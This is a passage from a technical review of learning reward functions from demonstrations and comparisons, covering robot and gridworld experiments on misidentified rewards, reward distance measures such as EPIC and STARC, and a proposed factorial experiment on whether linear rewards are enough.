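Rank2Reward turns u into a progress score between 0 and 1, p(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(s))). This score is unreliable in places the videos never show. In a small maze, it gave high values to areas the expert had not visited, and moving towards higher values didn't always lead to the goal. Yang, Tjia and colleagues therefore add a classifier D(s), which estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. The full reward is

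r(s) = log p(s) + α·log(D(s) / (1 − D(s))),

where α controls how strongly the learner stays near the expert's states. The progress score stays fixed while the policy trains, but the classifier keeps changing, as in GAIL.

The learner can finish a task faster than the demonstrator because the reward doesn't depend on time. It is less able to find a better way to do the task, since the classifier penalises unfamiliar states and the method assumes the videos are optimal.

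Yang, Tjia and colleagues compared Rank2Reward on a real robot arm with a state-only version of GAIL, which is nearly the same method without the progress score. Both could reach for a target, but only Rank2Reward learned to open a drawer, draw, and push an object around an obstacle. When sweeping objects off a table, Rank2Reward left none behind, while GAIL left 60%. In simulation, Rank2Reward was clearly better than the other methods on four of eight tasks, but a method based on matching whole trajectories did better on two. These results support learning from progress, but they don't test the linear-reward assumption because all the rewards use neural networks.

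A later method, *TimeRewarder*, predicts how far apart in time two frames are, not just which came first. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) report almost perfect success on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks with 200,000 steps of practice each. This was better than training on the rewards the task designers wrote by hand.

### What missing actions hide

Two actions can lead to the same next state but require different amounts of effort. A robot can hold the same pose with its joints relaxed or strained by opposing forces. If the recording shows only the pose, it contains no evidence about which one the demonstrator chose, and a reward that depends only on the pose gives both the same value.

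T-REX had this problem with the simulated robots. Its networks received only states, so they couldn't penalise effort directly. Brown and colleagues therefore added the standard control penalty, which discourages large joint torques, to the learned reward before training the policy. They checked that the penalty alone doesn't make a robot move forward, so the running came from the learned reward. But the size of the penalty and the scaling of the networks' outputs, rather than the ranking, determined how much effort an increase in speed was worth.

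A linear reward with one feature for speed and another for squared torque can express a trade-off between them, but a network that takes only states as input can't, however expressive it is. If only one action can produce each transition, a reward on transitions can also penalise effort, because the two states determine the action. Otherwise, a network can at best penalise visible signs of effort, such as jerky movement.

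### Transfer to a different body or environment

Leaving out actions can also help. If a robot carries a heavier load or has a worn motor, the same torques produce different movements, so copying the demonstrator's actions no longer works, but a reward for moving forward still describes the task. Burnwal and colleagues therefore argue that learning from observation can support transfer between agents with different dynamics.

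The AIRL experiment with the disabled legs supports part of this argument, since the only reward that worked on the damaged robot was the one that depended on state alone. But AIRL's demonstrations included actions, so the advantage came from leaving actions out of the reward, which a learner can do even when its data contain them.

Transfer also requires the true reward to depend only on states. If the demonstrator cares about effort, a heavier load changes the best speed, and a reward that omits effort can't account for this. A state-only reward also doesn't remove all the ambiguity from potential shaping, as the conditions for AIRL's guarantee showed.

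Methods that match transitions also require the learner to be able to make the expert's transitions. Suppose the expert covers 3 metres per step and the learner can cover at most 2. A perfect discriminator can distinguish every learner step from the expert's, so D is 1 and GAIfO's reward is zero whatever the learner does. A reward that increases with speed, which T-REX might learn, would still be higher for a 2-metre step than for a 1-metre step.

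Burnwal and colleagues describe two ways around this. A learner can match only the states the expert visits, which brings back the problem of the two agents on the ring. Or it can identify the transitions it can make and give the others less weight. Researchers are still working on the second approach. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) builds on BCO. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it can reproduce.

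## Rewards that fit the data and fail when optimised

Demonstrations and comparisons cover only some of the states a policy can reach. A learned reward also assigns values to the other states, and those values can't be checked against the data.

In the coat and heating example, suppose a person compares the states 00, 10 and 01 but never sees 11. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, unlimited comparisons show that 10 and 01 are each worth exactly 1 more than 00. The linear reward a + b, with weights (1, 1), fits these choices perfectly, but it predicts a reward of 2 for 11, whose true reward is 0. A planner that uses this linear reward wears the coat and runs the heating forever. At γ = 0.9, this policy has a return of 20 under the learned reward and 0 under the true one.

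A more flexible class contains every reward of the form

R = a + b + c·ab.

All of these fit the comparisons equally well, because ab is zero in the three observed states. The reward of state 11 is 2 + c, which is 0 under the true reward (c = −2) and 2 under the linear one (c = 0).

Neither class is safe here. The linear reward always predicts 2 for state 11, so a designer can work out in advance what it will do there, whereas the flexible reward's prediction depends on the details of training and could be anything. If the person later compares all four states, each pair equally often, the flexible learner finds c = −2, while both linear weights fall to zero.

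### How a learner fills the gap

The small network from earlier shows how c can depend on chance. Its second hidden unit, h₂, equals ab, so comparisons among 00, 10 and 01 never change that unit's output weight. If the weight starts at −0.5, the trained network gives 11 a reward of 1.5. If it starts at 0.3, the reward is 2.3. The usual penalty on large weights would shrink this weight towards zero, moving the reward towards the linear answer.

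*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) tested larger networks on the same function, relabelled. The networks received 15 yes-or-no inputs, of which only two mattered, and never saw those two switched on together. They learned from the function's values, which are more informative than comparisons. A Transformer and a model with random fixed features both came close to the linear answer. A network with four hidden layers gave some weight to the correct product. If that share is α, the network's reward for 11 is 2 − 2α, so a planner still prefers 11 to 10 when α is below one half.

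Abbe and colleagues describe this as a tendency to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data. They prove it for some simple models, but it isn't dependable. In a related test where one of the two relevant inputs never changed during training, one type of Transformer put from almost none to 55% of the weight on the product, depending only on the two inputs' positions in the list. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) shows that the tendency can also fail when the inputs are integers instead of yes-or-no values.

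For continuous inputs, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of networks built from units like h₁ and h₂ becomes almost a straight line along any direction from the origin just outside the range of the training data. Suppose someone whose ideal temperature is 21 degrees compares only temperatures between 10 and 20. They tend to prefer the warmer one, so a network trained on these comparisons would probably continue the upward trend and rate 40 degrees above 21, as a linear reward would. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the result does not automatically extend to the smoother units common in current networks.

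The two classes differ more when the true function is linear, because a linear model then needs less varied data to recover it. It can do so from examples that span as many independent directions as there are features. Xu and colleagues prove that a network can also recover the function, but their proof assumes examples in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant or some inputs had only one sign.

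### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Errors in unobserved states do more harm under optimisation than their average size suggests. Suppose there are 100 such states, all with a true reward of 0, and the learned reward has independent, normally distributed errors there with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about 0, but the largest is typically about 2.5. If the best observed state is worth 1, a planner that can reach every state will choose an unobserved one.

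Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found failures of this kind in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They recorded 324 trajectories by adding various amounts of noise to a good policy, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward network on these labels, tested it on pairs from 60 separate trajectories, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

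| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned return of the learned-reward policy | Learned return of the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the policies that failed scored higher under the learned reward than the ones that succeeded. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning failed to optimise the learned reward, because the successful policies would then have scored higher.

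The feeding robot learned the wrong function of a relevant input. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows. Almost all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, so a reward that increases with d fits them just as well. Beyond the mouth, the true reward falls but the learned reward keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

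The network was expressive enough to avoid this mistake, since it could represent −|d| as −max(0, d) − max(0, −d), but it lacked examples from the other side. A linear reward with d as its feature would make the same mistake even with those examples, while one with |d| as its feature could not.

### Inputs, capacity and ready-made features

The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance to the target minus the squared size of the action, so it is linear in those two quantities. Tien and colleagues did not test a linear reward model, but they varied three things that affect how much the network has to learn that a designer would otherwise specify.

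They first removed *distractors*, which are inputs that do not affect the true reward. In Reacher these include joint angles and joint speeds. Performance improved almost steadily as they removed more distractors. In the training data, faster joints coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive effect. The trained policy then folded the arm and spun it very fast, which turned the small effect into a large reward. Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because d is a relevant input.

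Larger networks gave mixed results. With the full set of comparisons, they steadily improved the feeding policy. In Reacher, performance rose at first and then dropped below that of the smallest network, and with only 780 comparisons, larger networks generally did worse. In one case, the larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233, on a scale where 0 means equivalent rewards) but further from it on the states reached during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

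The test with a ready-made feature is the most relevant to linearity. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but Tien and colleagues found that it still failed with more data, greater capacity, error-free labels and no distractors. Performance improved sharply when they added a single input that was 1 after a successful scratch and 0 otherwise, even though the network could in principle have computed this input itself.

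A designer of a linear reward would have to provide this kind of feature. The experiment therefore supports careful feature design, although it doesn't show that the rest of the reward should be linear. A fourth task, HalfCheetah, fits the same pattern. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives directly. With the full set of comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the policy trained on the true reward above the one trained on the learned reward.

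### Trading fit against complexity

A designer who doesn't know how flexible the reward should be can let the data influence the choice. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, adapt a standard method from statistics. The designer lists several reward classes, usually each contained in the next, and the learner picks the class and the reward within it that minimise

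misfit of the reward + 2 × complexity of the class.

If the expert's policy is optimal, small changes to it can't increase the return, so the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. To measure the misfit, the learner estimates this gradient for each demonstration and averages its size. The complexity term is an upper limit based on *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. For a weighted sum, the limit grows with the number and size of the features. It shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of demonstrations, so the method favours simple classes when data are scarce and allows richer ones as M grows.

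Qu and colleagues tested this on a simulated control problem whose true reward was quadratic in the state and the action. The five candidate classes ranged from rewards linear in both to rewards with cubic terms. With 1,000 demonstrations, the average misfit fell with each class up to the third, the smallest that contained the true reward, and then barely changed. The complexity penalty kept growing, so the sum of the two was lowest at the third class, and the learner selected one of the two simpler classes in only a few of 50 trials. All five classes are weighted sums of fixed features, so the experiment tested whether the method could choose among sets of features, but not whether it could choose between a linear reward and a network.

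The test was favourable because one of the candidates contained the true reward. A zero gradient also doesn't rule out constant rewards or shaped versions of the true reward.

Unobserved states are a bigger problem. In the coat and heating example without state 11, the linear class and the class with the product ab both fit perfectly. The linear class is then selected because its penalty is smaller, and it predicts 2 for 11. More comparisons of the same three states shrink both penalties, but the linear class's penalty stays smaller. If the data include 11, the linear class's misfit stays above zero, and with enough comparisons the class with the product is selected.

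### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Choosing the class by its accuracy on held-out comparisons has the same weakness. If the held-out comparisons also involve only 00, 10 and 01, every value of c gets the same score. A held-out set can expose overfitting to particular recordings, but it can't test a reward in states that are missing from both sets.

In experiments by Tien and colleagues, validation accuracy did not reliably predict even which of two rewards would produce the better policy. When they added different kinds of noise to the preference labels, a reward with an accuracy of 0.995 produced a worse policy than one that was trained on less data and had an accuracy of 0.985.

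Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a language model on a learned reward is slow if the reward gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model is likely to produce, even if every pair is in the right order. The paper's lower limit on the training time scales with the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller raises the limit tenfold. A less accurate reward with larger differences can therefore train a better model in the same time. This failure differs from the one in the robot tasks, where training successfully maximised the wrong reward.

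A held-out set is more useful if it breaks the correlations in the training data. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards on simulated tasks in which a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs was 0.98, but when they swapped the colours it fell to 0.54, close to chance. With camera images as input, it fell from 0.83 to 0.17, which means the reward was usually higher for the red cube, whatever its size. To design this test, someone has to suspect that colour might be a problem.

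### More varied comparisons

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons where the learned reward is unreliable, for example by having the algorithm select which comparisons people make. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, had ten people teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. A linear reward in these features is always highest near a corner of the area the robot can reach, so it can't favour a target in the middle.

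| Reward and questions | Accuracy after 15 questions | User rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |

With random questions, the flexible Gaussian process reward predicted people's answers no better than the linear one, although its shots got higher ratings. It did better on both measures only when the questions were well chosen. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The setting favours flexible rewards because it has only two features, which leaves few places unexplored. Bıyık and colleagues note that their method becomes computationally heavy with many features.

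Choosing questions is less effective when the learner can't create new behaviour. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, call it *reward confusion* when a reward depends on an irrelevant feature because it correlates with a relevant one. In some of their grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. When recordings show the agent going straight to the goal and stopping there, still water looks like the objective.

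The method keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a reward network. It repeatedly selects the recording whose rank would reduce the uncertainty most and asks a person to place it in a complete ranking. In a task with lava, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. However, the evidence across six tasks was modest, with five runs per method and almost no improvement in two tasks. Two other ways of choosing questions often did no better than the standard method. If no recording shows an agent standing still away from the goal, the method cannot reveal the mistake, whichever recordings it selects.

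Asking about the learner's own policy solves this in principle. In the coat example, the first policy would choose 11, and one round of comparisons would correct a flexible reward. Tien and colleagues tried a version of this in Reacher and the other tasks. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons with ten trajectories from the latest policy and continued training. The policies remained poor despite low test error. Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and a different schedule might work better, but it shows that new data from the policy don't always fix the problem.

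Adding more comparisons of the same kind helps less. Hwang and colleagues increased the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000, and the baseline methods improved only slightly on swapped colours. For language models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses training on altered answers that differ from the original in only one relevant attribute. Its theory assumes the reward is quadratic in yes-or-no attributes, which would cover the interaction between the coat and the heating.

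New data may help even without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses a task of finding the odd item in a list of foods. A reward model trained on lists of mostly fruit could succeed by learning to pick whatever is not fruit, and such models often scored no better than chance on other categories. A method that also used unlabelled lists from the new category learned the intended rule.

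### Fewer inputs, or reasons for each choice

Removing irrelevant inputs helped in Reacher and needs no extra comparisons, but someone has to know which inputs are irrelevant. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs describing the food from the feeding reward, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A linear reward with a short list of features carries the same risk of leaving out something that matters.

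Some recent methods are meant to separate relevant from irrelevant information during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for language models, where a reward might otherwise depend on the length of a response. Hwang and colleagues instead add a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of learned features, and training encourages the reward model to predict the choice from differences along that direction.

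In joint training on two tasks, adding reasons to the comparisons raised accuracy on swapped colours in the picking task from 0.60 to 0.82, or to 0.78 when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. In a set of four tasks the gain was smaller, and the standard method did slightly better on one of them. A program generated the labels and reasons, and people's explanations may be less reliable.

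The reward in these experiments is a dot product between learned features and a frozen encoding of the task description. The encoding supplies the weights, so the reward is linear in the features. Bayesian REX instead fixes the features and learns the weights. All the methods compared used this form of reward, so the improvement came from the additional information in the reasons.

### Uncertainty estimates

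A learner that can identify the states where its reward is unreliable can avoid them, but only if its reward class can represent the ways that reward might be wrong. In the coat example without 11, a Bayesian learner restricted to linear rewards infers that both weights are 1 and predicts a reward of 2 for 11, with no uncertainty about either.

A learner that allows an interaction stays uncertain about c. Suppose its prior for c is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The comparisons don't change this, so its estimate for 11 is 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A cautious planner might rate each state by the 5th percentile of its reward, which is about −1.3 for 11 and 1 for 10, and would correctly choose 10. But with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the 5th percentile for 11 is about 1.2, and the same planner chooses 11. Allowing the interaction makes caution possible, but whether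 caution works depends on the prior's standard deviation, which the comparisons can't be used to check.

Tien and colleagues tried a simpler precaution, penalising the policy for leaving the training data. They trained a second network to distinguish the recorded states and actions from those of a policy trained on the learned reward, then subtracted a penalty based on this network's output from that reward. None of the penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance got worse. The second network was also learned, and it stayed fixed during policy training, so the policy could exploit its errors too.

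## Experiments that would isolate the effect of linearity

Most published comparisons of linear and non-linear rewards also change the inputs, the data or the training objective, so they can't isolate the effect of linearity. A *factorial experiment* can, because it runs every combination of settings for a few factors, so each factor has pairs of results that differ only in that factor. This question needs three factors: the true reward, the reward class and the kind of data.

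### Sixty combinations

A small environment is best because a computer can find the exact optimal policy for any reward. Suppose a person in a room can put on or take off a coat, switch the heating on or off, and open or shut windows, which moves the street noise up or down one step on a scale from 0 to 10. Let a be 1 if the coat is on, b be 1 if the heating is on, and x be the noise level, which gives 44 states. One move in ten fails and changes nothing, so a recording that omits the actions leaves some doubt about what the person was trying to do.

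The experiment uses four true rewards:

- *Linear*: a + b.
- *Interaction*: 1 when exactly one of the coat and the heating is on, and 0 otherwise.
- *Threshold*: 1 when the noise is at 6 or below, and 0 otherwise.
- *History*: 1 when the coat has just gone on or come off, and 0 otherwise.

The five reward classes are a weighted sum of a, b and x; the same sum with the products ab, ax and bx added; a Gaussian process; a neural network; and one indicator per state. The table shows which rewards each class contains.

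| True reward | Linear | Linear with products | Gaussian process, network or indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | yes | yes |
| Interaction | no | yes | yes |
| Threshold | no | no | yes |
| History | no | no | no |

A Gaussian process, a large enough network and a set of indicators can all produce any 44 values. They differ in the values they assign to states that the data don't cover.

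The history reward is a control because no reward that depends only on the present state can express it. If the network beats the weighted sum there, the reason can't be that it found the true reward. Giving every class an extra input that indicates whether the coat has just changed should remove this limitation for all five, including the linear one.

The third factor is the kind of data. The experimenter makes one set of recordings and uses it in three versions: with actions, without actions, and without actions but with noisy judgements of which recording in a pair is better. The recordings vary in quality because the demonstrator is noisily rational, and every learner uses the correct formula for the demonstrator's noise. The training objective has to change with the kind of data, so the clean comparison is between reward classes trained on the same kind. The experimenter can then test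 whether the gap between classes depends on the kind of data.

Four rewards, five classes and three kinds of data make 60 combinations, or *cells*. The inputs, recordings and planner stay the same throughout. Each class also gets the same amount of tuning, for example 20 settings compared on the same validation data. Otherwise a network might beat a weighted sum only because the network was carefully tuned and the penalty on the sum's weights was badly chosen. The model of human choice must also stay fixed, because Knox and colleagues found that changing it alone affects how well a reward predicts people's preferences.

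To calculate the effect of leaving out the products, the experimenter measures how much adding them lowers the regret when the true reward has an interaction, and subtracts how much adding them lowers it when the true reward is linear. The subtraction removes any general benefit or harm from having more weights.

### One cell by hand

This example uses the interaction reward, the linear class and comparisons of single states, and ignores the noise level. Four pairs contain one good state and one bad one: 10 and 00, 01 and 00, 10 and 11, and 01 and 11. We assume the data contain each pair equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the person chooses the good state with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73.

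For each pair, subtract the features of the worse state from those of the better one. The differences are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). At zero weights the model predicts 0.50 for every pair, and the slope of the log-likelihood is

(0.73 − 0.50) × (average difference) = 0,

because the four differences cancel. The loss is convex, so zero weights are the best linear fit. Its log loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The true reward achieves

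−0.731 ln 0.731 − 0.269 ln 0.269 = 0.582.

Adding the product ab as a feature changes the feature differences to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (−1, 0, −1). The weights (1, 1, −2) give a reward gap of 1 for every pair, so this fit predicts a probability of 0.73 each time and has a log loss of 0.582.

With finite data, the two linear weights come out slightly above or below zero by chance. The planner turns on each feature that has a positive weight, however small. In large samples the two signs are independent, so half of all datasets lead the planner to 10 or 01 and the other half to 00 or 11. At γ = 0.9 the true return is either 10 or 0. The average is 5, but a researcher with one dataset would see only 10 or 0, and could conclude that the linear reward is perfect or useless.

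### The comparisons that are missing

Two comparisons would be worth running before the rest, because much of the case against linear rewards comes from experiments that lack them.

One is T-REX's ranking loss with a linear reward. T-REX changed the inputs and the scale of the tasks along with the reward class. On its simulated robots, a weighted sum could take the same state inputs, learn from the same clips and go through the same reinforcement learning. On Atari, a weighted sum of raw pixels would be a straw man. A fairer test has three versions:

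1. a linear reward on frozen, general-purpose features;
2. a small network on the same frozen features;
3. a network trained from the pixels up.

The gap between versions 1 and 2 measures the effect of linearity, and the gap between 2 and 3 measures the benefit of learning the features. Bayesian REX comes close to version 1 and T-REX to version 3, but neither provides version 2. The comparison should also include a constant positive reward, since survival alone explains part of T-REX's scores.

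Another experiment would compare feature matching with a network reward on the same inputs. The Objectworld and Google Maps experiments held the training method fixed, but the robot experiments in which GAIL beat the linear methods did not. A matched version would replace only GAIL's discriminator, using logistic regression on the same states and actions. The best logistic regression has zero weights exactly when the average features of the learner and the expert are equal, so this is a form of feature matching. An intermediate version could add squares and products of the inputs. If that closed most of the gap to the network, the choice of features would explain most of the gap.

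Bıyık and colleagues came closest to running the full design. In two simulated tasks, they crossed two kinds of true reward (linear and quadratic) with two reward classes (linear and Gaussian process), drawing new random coefficients for each of five runs. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs because it depended on how well a linear function could approximate that run's reward. Random actions mostly produce trajectories in which little happens, such as a car edging back and forth, so they selected a varied set of trajectories for the test questions.

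In their mini-golf study with people, Bıyık and colleagues didn't test a linear reward with random questions. They trained the linear model only on questions selected using that model, and these concentrated on the edges of the area the robot could reach. The linear and nonlinear models trained on selected questions therefore differed in their data as well as their class. Fitting both classes to answers to the same random questions would separate the effect of the class from that of the data, and the answers already collected should be enough to do this.

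### Reward distances: EPIC and STARC

Held-out likelihood is the easiest measure to compute, but it misses errors in states that don't appear in the held-out data. When the experimenter knows the true reward, comparing the learned reward with it directly can cover those states, but the comparison has to ignore differences due to potential shaping or scale.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced the first such measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces each reward with a standard version,

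C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping has raised the reward for leaving s, the term −R(s, A, S′) falls by the same amount, and the other terms deal similarly with s′ and with constants. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. A distance of 0 means equivalent rewards and 1 means opposite ones. Unrelated rewards have ρ = 0, so they are about 0.71 apart.

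For a reward that depends only on the state, C(R) reduces to γ times the reward of s′ minus the average reward. ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two rewards, a shortcut that *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses. In the coat and heating example, the linear reward a + b is wrong only in state 11, so its distance from the true reward depends heavily on the coverage:

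| Share of the coverage in state 11 | ρ | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.71 |

In all three cases a planner using a + b goes to 11 and earns nothing.

The EPIC experiments deliberately exposed the same weakness. In PointMaze, an agent steers around a wall to reach a goal. The experimenters learned rewards in several ways, trained policies on them in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and averaged the returns over nine training runs. They also wrote a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

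| Reward | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, random and expert policies | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
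| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with a small distance also had a good return in both mazes. For Mirage, the distance was consistent with the return only when the coverage mixed random and expert behaviour. With coverage from the expert alone, Mirage's distance was less than 0.001 even though its return was not good. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the opposite objection, that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where the reward's values are inaccurate. Evaluating on such transitions seems more like a strength in a study of transfer, as long as they are physically possible.

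EPIC also guarantees that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward and K is how many times more often the optimal policies make a transition than the coverage does. In the coat example with even coverage, K is 16 and the bound on the regret of a + b is 1,280. The largest possible regret is 10, so the bound is informative only if the distance D is below about 0.006.

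Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that follow regret more closely. A typical one has three steps:

1. Remove shaping by computing c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where V is the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and S′ follows the environment's real transition probabilities.
2. Divide by its length, so s(R) = c(R)/‖c(R)‖, or leave it alone if the length is zero.
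3. Take half the distance between the two results: d = ½‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that it bounds the worst-case regret from below as well as above, apart from constant factors, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. On this scale too, unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. (*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts them near 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 is √2/2.)

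EPIC and STARC differ in practice on the cell worked by hand. The best linear fit there is a constant reward. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so the EPIC distance is too, but the STARC distance is 0.5.

In small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance above, or 0.873 with a different norm. Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. On the Reacher robot arm, without the factor of one half, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is zero. The estimate for the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimated distances therefore put the rewards in the right order but were inaccurate. With 44 states, an experimenter can compute STARC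 exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

Neither distance can replace training a policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances from benchmark reference rewards over transitions from competent policies. The rank correlation between these distances and benchmark scores was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated walking and running robots. The transitions' narrow coverage may be partly responsible. Many different rewards can also train good policies. Where training is impractical, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) checks whether the learned and true rewards rank a varied set of trajectories in the same order.

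### Regret before and after a change

Regret in the training environment is the measure that matters for imitation, but it can be zero even when the learned reward is wrong. For example, the threshold reward is 1 when the noise is at 6 or below. A linear learner would fit something like −x, and its planner would shut every window and bring the noise down to 0. That policy is also optimal under the true reward, so its regret is zero.

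Now suppose new windows can't bring the noise below 6, but a faulty ventilator gives an even chance of 0 or 10 at every step. The linear reward is higher for the ventilator, because its average noise is 5. The true reward is 1 per step for a steady 6 and averages 0.5 with the ventilator. At γ = 0.9, planning with the linear reward therefore gives an expected discounted return of 5 instead of 10.

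The change must expose the suspected error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* shows this for transition noise, using two hand-written rewards in a small grid with a cliff. The two have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, although a test without slipping would have found no difference. A good experiment therefore needs some changes that remove the best option, some that add randomness, and some that force trade-offs between features. Changing the transitions or the discount factor can also separate rewards that differ only by shaping. The experimenter should choose all the changes before fitting any reward.

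### Telling the explanations apart

A learned reward can fail because the reward class is too small, the data are ambiguous, or the optimisation went wrong. Each cause should produce a different pattern of results across the experiment's cells.

| Observation | Class too small | Ambiguous data | Poor optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training data | stays above the true reward's loss | about equal to the true reward's loss | varies between runs, or exceeds that of a smaller class |
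| More data of the same kind | doesn't help | doesn't help | helps unreliably |
| A larger class | helps | doesn't help reliably | may hurt |
| Data on new states | doesn't help | helps | doesn't help reliably |
| An exact planner or better training | doesn't help | doesn't help | helps |

If linearity is the problem, the linear class should fail for the interaction reward with all three kinds of data, and adding products should fix the failure. Neither should happen when the true reward is linear. If products fix the interaction cells but not the threshold cells, the lesson is to choose better features. If only the network and the other flexible classes succeed in both, the case for them is stronger.

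Ambiguity is harder to recognise because a small class can hide it, as the linear class does when the data lack state 11. Agreement within one class is therefore poor evidence that the data determine the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests grouping rewards from different methods by their distance, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be right, but methods that use the same class can make the same mistakes. A better check is to fit several classes that predict the held-out data equally well, find the states where their rewards disagree, and collect data on those states.

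Two checks detect poor optimisation. The network class contains every linear reward in the same inputs, so its lowest possible training loss can't be higher than that of the linear class. If the trained network's loss is higher than the linear model's, its training has failed, and the result can't be used to compare reward classes. To check the planner, the experimenter can train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then compare their scores under the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did.

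### People, whose true reward is unknown

EPIC, STARC and regret all require the true reward, which is unknown for people. An intermediate step is to give people a known reward. Knox and colleagues taught participants the delivery task's rewards as amounts of money, and excluded those who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep. The participants made real choices, but the experimenters knew what those choices were supposed to maximise. The factorial design could do the same by paying people according to each of its four rewards.

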